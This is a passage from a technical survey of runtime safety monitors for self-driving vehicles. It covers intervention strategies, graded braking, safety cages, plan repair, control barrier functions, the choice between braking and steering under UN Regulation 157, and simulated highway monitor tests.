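The monitor has two interventions. Limiting the throttle keeps the car slow, with the static precondition that it is already slow. A full stop halts the car within its current gap band and holds it there, if the gap was long in the step before the stop began. The table compares two strategies.

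| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, medium gap | Full stop | Full stop |
| Slow, medium gap | Full stop | Limit throttle |
| Slow, short gap | Full stop | Limit throttle |
| Can the car be fast at a short gap? | No | No |
| Can it always reach every other state? | No | Yes |

Under strategy A, a car that comes within 6 metres of the wall stops and stays there until somebody moves it, so it can neither park nor reverse away. The strategy fails even the weaker permissiveness test, because the car never reaches a short gap. Under strategy B, the monitor stops a fast car at a medium gap, then releases the brakes and limits the throttle. The car can creep into the parking space, or back out and speed up again once the gap is long. A separate invariant would have to keep the car from touching the wall at walking pace.

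Each warning state could have either intervention, both or neither, which makes 64 possible strategies. Without a full stop in the fast state, the car can drive straight from a long gap to a short one at speed, so a branch-and-bound search can discard 32 strategies as soon as it examines that state. Strategy B is the only strategy that passes both tests and is minimal, meaning that removing any of its interventions would make it unsafe.

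### When no strategy passes

According to LAAS-CNRS, a search often fails because universal permissiveness is so demanding. Designers can then add an intervention or relax the permissiveness requirement. For example, if the robot that must not extend its arm at speed has only brakes, the monitor has to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, so the robot can never drive fast, even with its arm folded. Masson found that adding the arm lock solves this, because the monitor then needs to brake only when the arm is already out. But the robot may not need to drive fast to carry objects around a factory, in which case the brakes are enough. Masson's extension of SMOF lets designers specify the functions the robot must keep, instead of requiring every state to remain reachable.

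A new intervention may need new sensors. A full stop kept the airport robot from measuring the lamps it was meant to measure, so Masson and the robot's maker, Sterela, added an intervention that restricts steering towards the lamps and lets the robot drive past. Because this restriction is safe only for stationary obstacles, the robot also needed another lidar to distinguish low lamps from people. The resulting strategy stops the robot for anything tall and restricts its steering for anything low.

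The search also becomes slow as the model grows. When Masson represented the obstacle as a single point, the model had 16 warning states and SMOF found this strategy. A more realistic model, with several obstacles each able to occupy more than one zone, had 94 warning states. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster version that may skip solutions finished in four minutes without finding one. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simpler model, and used NuSMV to verify that it was safe and universally permissive. Strategies could therefore still be checked in a model where the search had failed to find one. This matters for cars because traffic adds many more states.

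SMOF handles each invariant separately, so the finished strategies can conflict. Masson's example is a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. The designers have to merge the models, list the pairs of interventions that must never coincide, and use NuSMV to check that they never do. They also have to retest permissiveness, since an intervention for one hazard can block states that the vehicle needs under another rule.

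### Graded responses

With separate warning and critical classes, a monitor can limit the throttle in warning states and take control only in critical ones. In the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, the warning band ran from 54 metres to 31.8. If the car loses 1 m/s² with the throttle closed, it leaves that band at 18.9 m/s and needs 26 metres to stop instead of 29. That 3-metre gain is about the length of the critical band. Meanwhile, the controller may start braking by itself. If the warning was a false alarm, the car has lost only a little speed.

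*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a graded monitor for a small rover driven by a four-layer neural network. The monitor uses laser measurements to the front and sides to place obstacles in one of three zones. It caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outermost zone and at 1 m/s for one in the next, and it stops the rover for one in the innermost. If there are no obstacles in these zones, the network's commands pass unchanged. The caps also limit the damage an attacker can do by multiplying the network's speed commands, and the designers built in a simulation of this attack.

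A supervisor in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts with a milder response. It predicts one or two steps ahead whether the time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed) will fall below a limit such as 1.5 seconds, or the time to collision below a limit such as 2 seconds. At low risk it sends the driver a hint to check the headway again, and at high risk it imposes emergency braking. The driver in the paper is a model of a human. A hint would have no effect on a neural network unless its designers had trained it to respond, so a throttle limit is a more practical first step for a learned controller.

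Terminology varies among designs of this kind. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a highway state critical if the safety rules forbid some of the controller's actions, for example because another car is alongside. This definition is broader than the one used here, since the car may have plenty of time left, and is closer to SMOF's warning state.

Fallbacks can also follow the condition of the vehicle's own software. The racing car in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) has three, which the system selects according to which module has failed and how badly:

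1. In a safe stop, the car slows to a halt while it continues to replan its path.
2. In an emergency stop, it follows the last safe emergency trajectory and halts as fast as possible.
3. In a hard emergency, it applies all the brakes and sets the steering straight.

Each step down the list requires less of the software to be working. The last step needs no plan, but it gives the least control over where the car ends up, which would matter more on a public road than on a racetrack. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), also about a racing car, has a shorter list of interventions for faults in estimating the car's position and motion. A degradation mode lowers the speed and tightens the planning limits, and an emergency stop brakes immediately while holding the heading as far as possible.

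Masson describes a similar order proposed by Kane and Koopman, in which a soft stop comes first and a hard stop follows if the system has not reached a safe state. The soft stop runs inside the main controller and is unavailable if that controller has failed, so the hard stop has to be independent. Tomashevskiy's lowest-risk rule needs no fixed order, so it can suit the situation better, but a wrong prediction can lead it to select the wrong fallback.

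### Virtual safety cages

Braking can increase continuously instead of in a few steps. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) sets a minimum braking level based on the time headway and the time to collision. The learned controller may brake harder than this minimum but not more gently.

| Time headway | Minimum braking | Time to collision | Minimum braking |
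|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.6 s | None | Over 2.5 s | None |
| 1.6 to 1.0 s | 20% rising to 50% | 2.5 to 1.5 s | 0% rising to 50% |
| 1.0 to 0.5 s | 50% rising to 100% | 1.5 to 1.0 s | 50% rising to 100% |
| 0.5 s or less | 100% | 1.0 s or less | 100% |

When headway and time to collision set different minimums for braking, the higher one applies. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 24 metres behind another travelling at 10 m/s, the headway is 1.2 seconds and the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. The headway rule requires at least 40 per cent braking and the time-to-collision rule only 5 per cent, so the car brakes at 40 per cent or more. The headway rule also applies when two cars are close together at equal speed, a case the time-to-collision rule does not cover. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and are 15 metres apart, the headway is half a second, which requires full braking.

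Kuutti and colleagues trained a neural network to follow another car on a simulated highway at a headway of 2 seconds. Over 5,000 training drives of up to five minutes each, the network collided 30 times without safety cages and never with them. They then tested what the networks had learned by switching the cages off. Neither network collided in 120 test drives, and the shortest headway was 1.69 seconds for the network trained with cages and 1.53 seconds for the one trained without them. The cages made a much bigger difference to a deliberately undersized network, which crashed in all 120 drives when trained without them. It never crashed when trained with them, although its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds.

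Only the collisions during training show what the cages do as a monitor. They occurred in a simulation of one lane with one other car, where a second neural network estimated how the self-driving car would respond to its pedals. The test drives show instead that cages can help a controller learn.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

A monitor can also change who drives. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for a parcel-delivery vehicle that has five driving modes and is supervised by a remote safety driver over a data link. The monitor uses the vehicle's speed and steering angle to compute a "clear zone" based on the braking path and a slightly larger "focus zone" around it, then checks both for obstacles with lidar. It also measures how sharp the camera images are and treats blurred ones as invalid.

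| Mode | Who drives | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Driving system | Wider safe zone |
| Limited autonomous | Driving system, with the remote driver overseeing it | Reduced speed and a smaller safe zone |
| Remote manual | Remote driver | Driver at the control centre |
| In-place manual | Driver in the vehicle | Driver on board |
| Emergency stop | Nobody steers a route; the vehicle brakes | A violated safety requirement or a remote request |

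The limited mode is for situations where the monitor is too restrictive. In the delivery scenario, the monitor stops the vehicle because the road narrows until its edges lie inside the safe zone. Waiting would not help, so the remote driver checks the scene and selects the limited mode, which lets the vehicle pass through slowly with a smaller safe zone. When children chasing a ball cause a stop, the remote driver waits until they have left and then restores full autonomy. When leaves cover a camera, the remote driver has to ask the postman to remove them.

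Aniculaesei and colleagues tested parts of this scenario with a one-eighth-scale model car and with a full-size vehicle on a test track. They drove the full-size vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the monitor until the vehicle always stopped at least a metre short. They also filtered the lidar data until the vehicle could circle the track without needless stops. These trials show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail elsewhere, because the team tuned the monitor on the same tests.

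### Repairing a plan or rejecting it

Some warning states leave enough time to correct the vehicle's plan instead of braking. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), built for Apollo, intercepts the planned trajectory before it reaches the control module. It computes how close the plan comes to breaking a rule written in signal temporal logic. If the margin is too small, REDriver adjusts the part of the plan, such as the speed, that is most likely to restore the margin. The aim is to gain as much margin as possible for each unit of change to the plan and the commands.

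One such rule comes from Chinese traffic law. If the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within three seconds unless it is turning right. If a plan would carry the car over the line at 3.9 m/s as the light turns red, lowering the planned speed a few seconds earlier would be enough to obey the rule. Sun and colleagues found that REDriver made Apollo break fewer traffic laws in scenarios designed to provoke violations. They assume accurate sensor data. A small repair is also possible only while there is still time for it to take effect.

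In a critical state, the intervention must also override the original plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a safety runtime for self-driving vehicles, describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requested braking, but the software kept the original plan because it scored higher than the request. The monitor braked later but did not prevent a collision. In the same encounter, the AutoAgent0 runtime blocked forward motion and held the car still while the animals crossed.

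A second encounter involved a pedestrian. A monitor that relied on uncertainty in the planner's scores raised a warning, but it could intervene only if the warning lasted for three consecutive updates. The warning ended too soon, and the car hit the pedestrian. AutoAgent0 instead checked the proposed trajectory, rejected it and held the brake before driving on. The RSS monitor also avoided this collision, so the two encounters show particular weaknesses but are not enough to rank the methods.

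### Handing control back

If braking and release share a single threshold, the chatter described earlier can recur many times a minute. Suppose the monitor checks the speed every tenth of a second and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the car exceeds 20 m/s. The controller accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever it has control. One cycle of braking slows the car by 0.3 m/s, the monitor releases the brakes, and three cycles later the car is over the limit again. The table compares this release rule with two others.

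| The monitor releases the brakes | Brakes on | Brakes off | Brakings per minute | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 150 | About 19.7 m/s |
| Below 18 m/s | 0.7 s | 2.1 s | 21 | About 18 m/s |
| After at least 2 s | 2 s | 6 s | 7 or 8 | About 14 m/s |

The second threshold reduces switching because the controller has to speed the car up by 2 m/s before it can trigger the brakes again. The minimum takeover time reduces switching further, but the car slows to 14 m/s, which could surprise the driver behind. The timer can also run out while the car is still in danger, so the monitor should release control only when the time is up and the state is safe. The F1/10 monitor described earlier combined these conditions by requiring 30 safe control periods.

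Neither rule removes the cause of the switching, which is that the controller keeps accelerating towards a speed above the limit. If the monitor capped the throttle instead, the car would settle at 20 m/s without switching. Braking that starts from zero and grows with the danger also helps. Kuutti and colleagues' time-to-collision cage brakes this way, but their headway cage jumps from no braking to 20 per cent at 1.6 seconds. Their controller had a target headway of 2 seconds, which left a margin, but one with a target of 1.6 seconds could trigger the jump repeatedly.

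A monitor may keep control because it has had to intervene repeatedly. Masson describes a design by Bloem and colleagues in which the monitor corrects the controller's output for a set number of steps, changing it as little as possible. If the controller makes another error within those steps, the monitor stops trying to limit its interference and only enforces safety. The rover's monitor and the Connected Dependability Cage rely on a person to end the intervention. A human operator must acknowledge the rover's safety stop before the network can drive again, and only the safety driver can release the delivery vehicle's emergency brake. This prevents rapid switching, but the vehicle stays where it is until somebody responds, even in a live traffic lane.

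Designers can also reduce switching by delaying the trigger, as in the monitor that intervened only after three consecutive warnings, but the delay uses up stopping distance. At ten updates a second, the third warning comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time, more than the depth of the critical band in the earlier example. Delaying the release of an intervention does not use up stopping distance.

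## Braking or steering first

A monitor that can both brake and steer needs a rule for which to try first. Most try braking first. The case for this is strong at town speeds and weaker on a motorway, because a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to swerve grows only in proportion to its speed.

### Four reasons to brake, and their limits

Braking can make a collision less severe even when it doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example at 20 m/s, braking from 27 metres came too late to prevent the collision but removed 92 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. A swerve that fails can end in a collision at nearly full speed. The benefit of braking is smaller on ice, where the same car might decelerate at only 2.5 m/s² and lose 29 per cent of its energy. If the next lane is empty, a swerve might avoid the collision.

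Braking also keeps the car in its own lane, out of the way of traffic in the others. But even when braking is the right choice, braking too hard can cause a collision with the car behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 41 metres from an obstacle, when its brakes take effect, and another car is following 25 metres behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes fully, at 8 m/s², it stops 16 metres short of the obstacle and the follower hits it at 12.6 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops 1 metre short and the follower stops 1.7 metres behind it.

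A monitor can brake in a straight line without any information about the next lane. Before swerving, it has to check that the lane exists, is clear alongside the car, and has no vehicle approaching fast from behind. But braking depends on the grip of the road, which a car often cannot measure until it is already on the slippery part.

Straight-line braking is simple to verify. Engineers can describe it with one formula and check it on a test track, whereas a swerve depends on speed, grip, free width and surrounding traffic. Even verified braking cannot prevent a collision if the car is already too close to stop in time.

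Emergency braking also lowers rear-end collisions on real roads by up to 52 per cent, according to Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026). This supports having automatic brakes, but it is not a comparison with automatic steering.

### Stopping distance and swerving distance

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. To steer around an obstacle instead, it has to move sideways by some width w. At a constant sideways acceleration a_y, this takes √(2w/a_y) seconds, during which the car travels v·√(2w/a_y) metres along the road.

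Take b = 8 m/s², a_y = 5 m/s² and w = 2 metres, which lets a car 1.8 metres wide clear another of the same width with 20 centimetres to spare. The sideways movement takes 0.89 seconds at any speed. The two distances are equal when

v = 2b·√(2w/a_y) = 16 × 0.89 ≈ 14.3 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. Below that speed braking needs less road, and above it swerving does.

The simple formula underestimates the distance needed to swerve, because sideways acceleration takes time to build up as the wheels turn and the tyres develop force. *Towards Bi-Dimensional driver models for automated driving system safety requirements* (2023) therefore models evasive lane changes with a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the sideways acceleration takes 0.4 seconds to rise steadily to 5 m/s², the movement takes 1.09 seconds instead of 0.89, and the braking and swerving distances are equal at 17.4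 m/s (63 km/h). The last column of the table gives the speed at which the car would hit the obstacle if it braked from the longer swerving distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Swerving distance, simple formula | Swerving distance with build-up | Impact speed if it brakes instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.9 m | 10.9 m | Stops in time |
| 14 m/s | 12.3 m | 12.5 m | 15.2 m | Stops in time |
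| 20 m/s | 25 m | 17.9 m | 21.7 m | 7.2 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 26.8 m | 32.6 m | 19.4 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 35.8 m | 43.5 m | 30.1 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the collisions that only steering can prevent are fairly mild, with impact speeds of up to 7.2 m/s. At 30 m/s, they include impacts at nearly 20 m/s, which can kill.

The car also has to straighten up. By the simple formula, it is moving sideways at 4.5 m/s when it has shifted 2 metres. Stopping that sideways movement at the same rate takes another 2 metres, so the whole manoeuvre takes about the width of a lane. If a barrier leaves only 2 metres of room, the car must start and finish its sideways movement within them, which takes 1.26 seconds. At 20 m/s the car travels 25.3 metres in that time, so steering no longer has an advantage over braking.

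Braking and turning also share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can produce 8 m/s² in total, a car turning at 5 m/s² has √(8² − 5²) ≈ 6.2 m/s² left for braking, and a car braking at the full 8 m/s² has nothing left for turning. A monitor that switches from full braking to swerving must first ease off the brakes.

Low grip hurts braking more than steering. Cutting grip to a quarter makes the stopping distance four times as long but only doubles the swerving distance, because grip appears under a square root in the second formula. On black ice that allows 2.45 m/s² in any direction, a car at 20 m/s needs 82 metres to stop. By the simple formula, it could move 2 metres sideways in 26 metres if it used all its grip for turning, but it would then be on the verge of a skid, with no grip left to correct an error.

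### Where the critical boundary moves at 20 m/s

In the earlier example, a monitor that could only brake had a critical band from 29 to 31.8 metres. With steering added, V also contains states from which the car can swerve but not stop. If the next lane is free and steering has the same 0.2-second delay as braking, the simple formula lowers the edge of V to 21.9 metres, and the critical band runs from there to 24.2 metres. Accounting for the build-up of sideways force moves the band to between 25.7 and 28.1 metres. Both steering bands assume that the controller does not steer during the cycle before the monitor acts. The monitor would need more room if the controller steered the wrong way.

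The car at 27 metres, which was unrecoverable by braking, is now in a critical state, but only while the next lane stays free. If another car draws alongside, the edge of V moves back to 29 metres and the ego vehicle becomes unrecoverable, even though it is no closer to the obstacle than the monitor allowed. A monitor that relies on steering should therefore treat the loss of the free lane as a hazard and start braking before the lane is blocked.

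The obstacle's shape also matters if the monitor may steer. A straight-line braking calculation needs only the distance to the obstacle's near edge, but steering around the obstacle also requires measuring its width correctly. The boundary that Zhao and colleagues learned from recorded evasive manoeuvres was round for a circular obstacle and stretched out for an elliptical one.

### Harm to other road users

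A monitor designed to protect the ego vehicle can move a collision elsewhere. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) simulated three vehicles in a line, with the first braking as hard as it could. The second began to react after 0.5 seconds and the third after 0.8 seconds. The vehicles were travelling at 18 to 22 m/s with gaps of 5 to 10 metres, far smaller than in normal driving, and the middle vehicle had slightly better brakes than the others. The vehicles exchanged their speeds, positions and braking limits by radio, and the middle one chose how to brake.

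Wang and colleagues scored harm by the square of the closing speed at impact, adjusted for the vehicles' masses. The table gives results for 10,000 random scenarios.

| How the middle vehicle brakes | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| At the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| By a learned policy with a fallback (two versions) | 59.0% and 59.7% | 5.7 and 5.6 |

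The learned policy could vary its braking from moment to moment. In one scenario, one version accelerated briefly before braking hard. The vehicle fell back on the best constant braking rate whenever the learned policy's predicted harm was higher than that rate's. With a policy that had not finished training, this fallback reduced the average harm from 12.2 to 7.4.

The middle vehicle could not have prevented many of the remaining collisions. If all three vehicles start at 20 m/s, the last one needs 16 metres more to stop than the first, so the two gaps must total at least 16 metres. In these tests they totalled 15 metres on average. The results show that full braking can be a poor choice in a tight line of vehicles, but the remedy relies on radio messages that most cars do not send.

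Swerving can shift harm to people in the next lane. Suppose the ego vehicle, at 20 m/s, moves into the path of a car that is 15 metres behind in the next lane and doing 30 m/s. If that car's driver reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s², he needs a gap of 18.3 metres to slow to the ego vehicle's speed without hitting it, so he hits it at a relative speed of about 6 m/s. This driver had no part in the original danger, whereas the follower in the earlier example was already too close to stop behind a car braking hard.

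### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a common way to build the filters mentioned earlier, which adjust the controller's command by degrees. The designer defines a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero at the boundary of the safe set and positive inside it. The monitor then allows h to fall, but only at a limited rate that shrinks as h approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

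Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, h cannot decrease, so the vehicle cannot cross the boundary. For h to be a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have a command that satisfies this condition.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance. Take α(h) = 0.5h, brakes of 8 m/s² and, for simplicity, no delay. At 20 m/s, the condition gives the following limits:

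| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −7 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's. If the controller is already braking at 5 m/s² with 45 metres to go, the filter changes nothing.

Finding a suitable h is much harder for a car that can steer and skid. One approach is to simulate a fallback manoeuvre for a few seconds from the current state and use the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as h. The filter then keeps that manoeuvre available without necessarily carrying it out. But if the only fallback is braking, the filter may slow a car that is already steering safely round an obstacle, because the car could no longer stop before reaching it.

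### Several fallbacks on black ice

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, gave the filter a library of fallbacks. Their highway version contained four: braking to a stop, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, and continuing with the main controller's own plan. At each step, the filter

1. simulates every fallback for three seconds,
2. discards those that would break a safety limit,
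3. works out which commands would keep each remaining fallback available,
4. selects the fallback that leaves the widest choice of commands, and
5. makes the smallest change to the controller's command that falls within that choice.

If no fallback passes, the filter applies the one with the largest margin, as a best effort.

Kim and colleagues tested it in simulation on a three-lane road at a target speed of 10 m/s. The main controller followed its lane and ignored obstacles. One or two obstacles stood on a patch of black ice with a quarter of the normal grip, and the car had no information about the lower grip until it reached the patch. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that stopping was a valid fallback on the dry road. The table covers four filters, each with a single fallback, and gives the percentage of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the filter without a valid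 command.

| Filter | Stop | Change left | Change right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Gatekeeper | 78% | 76% | 82% |
| Backup CBF | 62% | 34% | 35% |
| Policy CBF | 78% | 30% | 14% |

The library filter had no failures in 100 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. An older method that also compared several fallbacks had no failures either, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, too slow to keep up with a main controller that issued a new plan every 50 milliseconds. The library filter took about 6 milliseconds.

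Even with several fallbacks to choose from, a variant of the library filter that selected whichever one required the smallest immediate correction failed in 34 per cent of trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that small corrections can leave the car with little freedom to act later. This matters to designers who want a monitor to interfere as little as possible at every moment, since a slightly larger correction now may keep the car out of an unrecoverable position two seconds later.

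The test favoured steering in two ways. At least one of the three lanes was always free of obstacles, and Kim and colleagues describe no other traffic, so a lane change could not endanger anybody. Their car model also brakes only with its rear wheels. If these carry half the weight, the car needs about 41 metres to stop from 10 m/s on the ice, whereas a car braking with all four wheels would need about 20. The failure rates for stopping are therefore probably higher than they would be for a real car. Steering alone was not always safe either, as the car spun on the ice in one trial with a fixed lane change to the left.

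The same paper includes a clearer case where stopping is the wrong response. A simulated hospital robot met stretchers that filled a narrow corridor and moved faster than it could. Stopping left the robot in their path, and they caught up with it if it retreated. The library filter, whose fallbacks also included entering a side room, succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, compared with 14 for the best single-fallback filter, which had the robot retreat the way it had come.

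A library needs more fallbacks when the escape route is narrower. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a simulated drone, failures fell from 8 to 0 in 100 trials as the number of directions rose from 4 to 64. They also prove that if some manoeuvre would clear the obstacles by a metre, and one of the library's simulated paths stays within a metre of it throughout, then the library contains a safe manoeuvre. The proof assumes that the safety margin is a plain distance, and it covers only the simulated horizon, which was three seconds on the highway. A car on ice at 10 m/s takes more than four seconds to stop, even with four-wheel braking.

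### An earlier safeguard that learned to change lanes

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier monitor that weighed braking against steering by simulating many possible futures up to nine seconds ahead. It first estimated how safely the car's own driving program would drive, then tried combinations of braking, coasting, light acceleration and sideways movement. It intervened only if one of these combinations was safer by a set amount and the gap ahead was shorter than the RSS distance.

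The tests used a simulated three-lane highway full of aggressive drivers. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds with the same car-following program in control.

| Safeguard | Actions available | Collisions | Hard brakes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule (RSS) | Braking | 61 | 666 | None |
| Learned | Braking | 54 | 420 | None |
| Worst-case rule (reachable sets) | Braking and lane changes | 66 | 687 | About 6 |
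| Learned | Braking and lane changes | 43 | 28 | About 340 |

The worst-case rule almost never changed lanes because it could rarely rule out a car in the next lane accelerating into the space. The learned safeguard replaced nearly all its hard braking with lane changes. It had 43 collisions with lane changes available and 54 without them, but that difference could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues also used the results to estimate collision rates in ordinary traffic. With lane changes available, the learned safeguard's rate fell from 4.8 to 2.4 per million kilometres. But the worst-case safeguards' rate also fell, from 8.0 to 4.1, and about six lane changes can hardly explain that drop. The estimated rates are therefore weak evidence for steering.

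These lane changes were gentler than emergency swerves, each taking 4.5 seconds to complete, and the car could brake at only 4 m/s², half the rate in the examples above. The safeguard did well by moving over early, in what this terminology calls a warning state, while it still had time to do so gently.

### What the regulations require

The clearest official rules on whether to brake or steer first are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. They must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. This requirement therefore rests on the assumption that braking will be enough for any obstacle the sensors detect in time.

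An "imminent collision risk" exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. For the example car at 20 m/s, with its 0.2-second delay, this begins at 44 metres, well inside the warning band. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It must brake, up to full force if necessary, "and/or" may steer around the obstacle. It must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has gone or the driver has switched the system off.

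Crossing a lane marking to escape is subject to further conditions:

- The system must aim to avoid it if the danger was within sensor range before it became imminent.
- It must be at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for everyone else.
- The sensors must provide enough information about the road ahead, alongside and behind.
- It must not cause another collision or force a vehicle in the other lane to "unmanageably decelerate".
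- The car must aim to return to its lane afterwards.

In effect, braking comes first for hazards the car could have anticipated, and steering across a lane is reserved for sudden ones. The summaries of later amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which run to mid-2025, mention no change to these conditions.

The regulation also specifies when a system must avoid a car that cuts in, and this rule assumes braking. If the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

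v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. This corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a difference of 5 m/s, the limit is a gap of 3.8 metres, and a swerve with the delay and build-up used above would need 6.4. For a difference of 20 m/s, the limit is 40 metres, and a swerve would need only about 26. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), at the European Commission's research centre, found the same pattern when they added evasive lane changes to one of the regulation's reference models. The benchmark became more demanding, above all at large speed differences.

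Cars driven by people have separate emergency systems. Under Regulation 157, emergency braking and emergency steering are among the functions that must stay on when the driver switches off automated lane keeping. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets requirements for emergency lane-keeping systems, which warn the driver and correct the car's path when it leaves its lane unintentionally. GlobalAutoRegs lists 11 January 2026 as the date a UN version took effect. These systems steer a drifting car back into its lane, so their approval does little to show whether a car can safely swerve out of it.

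### When each order is justified

Braking first is better if the car can stop in time, though when another vehicle is following closely, the car should brake only as hard as the gap ahead requires. Braking first is also better below about 60 km/h on a dry road, where swerving takes more room than stopping.

At higher speeds, a car can be too close to an obstacle to stop but still able to swerve around it. Whether it should brake or swerve then depends on how reliable the swerve is. The following figures assume that a failed swerve ends in a full-speed collision with something stationary, and they use kinetic energy as a rough measure of harm. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes from the swerving distance in the table hits the obstacle with 13 per cent of its original energy, so swerving does less harm on average only if it succeeds more than 87 per cent of the time. The required success rate falls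 to 58 per cent at 30 m/s and 43 per cent at 40 m/s. It is much higher if the swerve might hit a pedestrian or an oncoming car.

Steering first is therefore justified at motorway speeds when an obstacle appears too late for braking, the sensors have already confirmed that the next lane is clear ahead and behind, and engineers have tested the swerve at the road's current level of grip. The monitor has to keep checking the next lane before any emergency begins, because at 30 m/s the car takes about 0.8 seconds to cross the stretch where steering can still avoid the obstacle but braking cannot. If the sensors cannot detect traffic behind the car, the monitor should brake, even when the car will not stop in time.

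A monitor doesn't need a fixed order if it can simulate each manoeuvre in every cycle and compare the results, as Kim and colleagues' filter does. This is the best option on roads where grip varies, if the simulation uses the right grip. If the car detects ice only on reaching it, the monitor must already have kept enough distance for whichever manoeuvre still works there.

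## Simulated tests of rule-based and verified monitors

Researchers usually test a monitor on a controller and traffic they choose themselves, so two monitors are rarely tested on the same problem. The ABZ 2025 case study is a partial exception. ABZ is a conference on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove that it meets the specification. For the 2025 conference, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk specified a highway safety controller and supplied trained driving agents for highway-env, the simulator that draws cars as rectangles. Responses to the case study included a set of if-then rules, a search that looks a short way ahead in time, and a condition derived from a proof.

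The case study has a one-lane and a three-lane highway, with all traffic moving the same way. Each road has an ordinary agent and an adversarial agent. During training, the ordinary agent lost reward for collisions and gained it for driving fast and keeping right. The adversarial agent gained reward for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, so it learned to crash. Using the adversarial agent tests whether a monitor can restrain a controller that repeatedly selects unsafe actions, but not how often a competent controller would need restraining.

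### The Asmeta enforcer

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, wrote their monitor as an abstract state machine, which is a program made of if-then rules. The monitor receives each action the agent chooses and can replace it. They tested four versions:

- The super-safe version brakes if the gap is shorter than the RSS following distance in the worst case, with the ego vehicle at top speed and the car ahead stationary.
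- The slower version brakes if the gap is shorter than the RSS distance at the current speeds.
- The faster version adds a rule that speeds the car up when the gap is well above that distance.
- The keep-right version, for three lanes, also moves the car to the right when the next lane is free.

Researchers used a model checker to prove statements such as "if the gap is at or below the RSS distance, the next action is to slow down". This shows that the program follows its rules. Whether the rules prevent collisions depends on the RSS assumptions and on what "slow down" does in the simulator.

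Bombarda and colleagues ran each of 24 configurations 50 times. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, with one or two decisions per second. The table shows the total number of crashes for each road and agent.

| Road and agent | Crashes without the enforcer | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| One lane, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Three lanes, ordinary | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
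| Three lanes, adversarial | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Crashes fell from 210 in 400 runs to 1 in 800, but agents trained to crash caused 200 of the 210. The other ten, by the ordinary agent on three lanes, are better evidence of how the enforcer would affect a controller that someone might use. That agent crashed ten times in 100 runs without the enforcer and never in 100 runs with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

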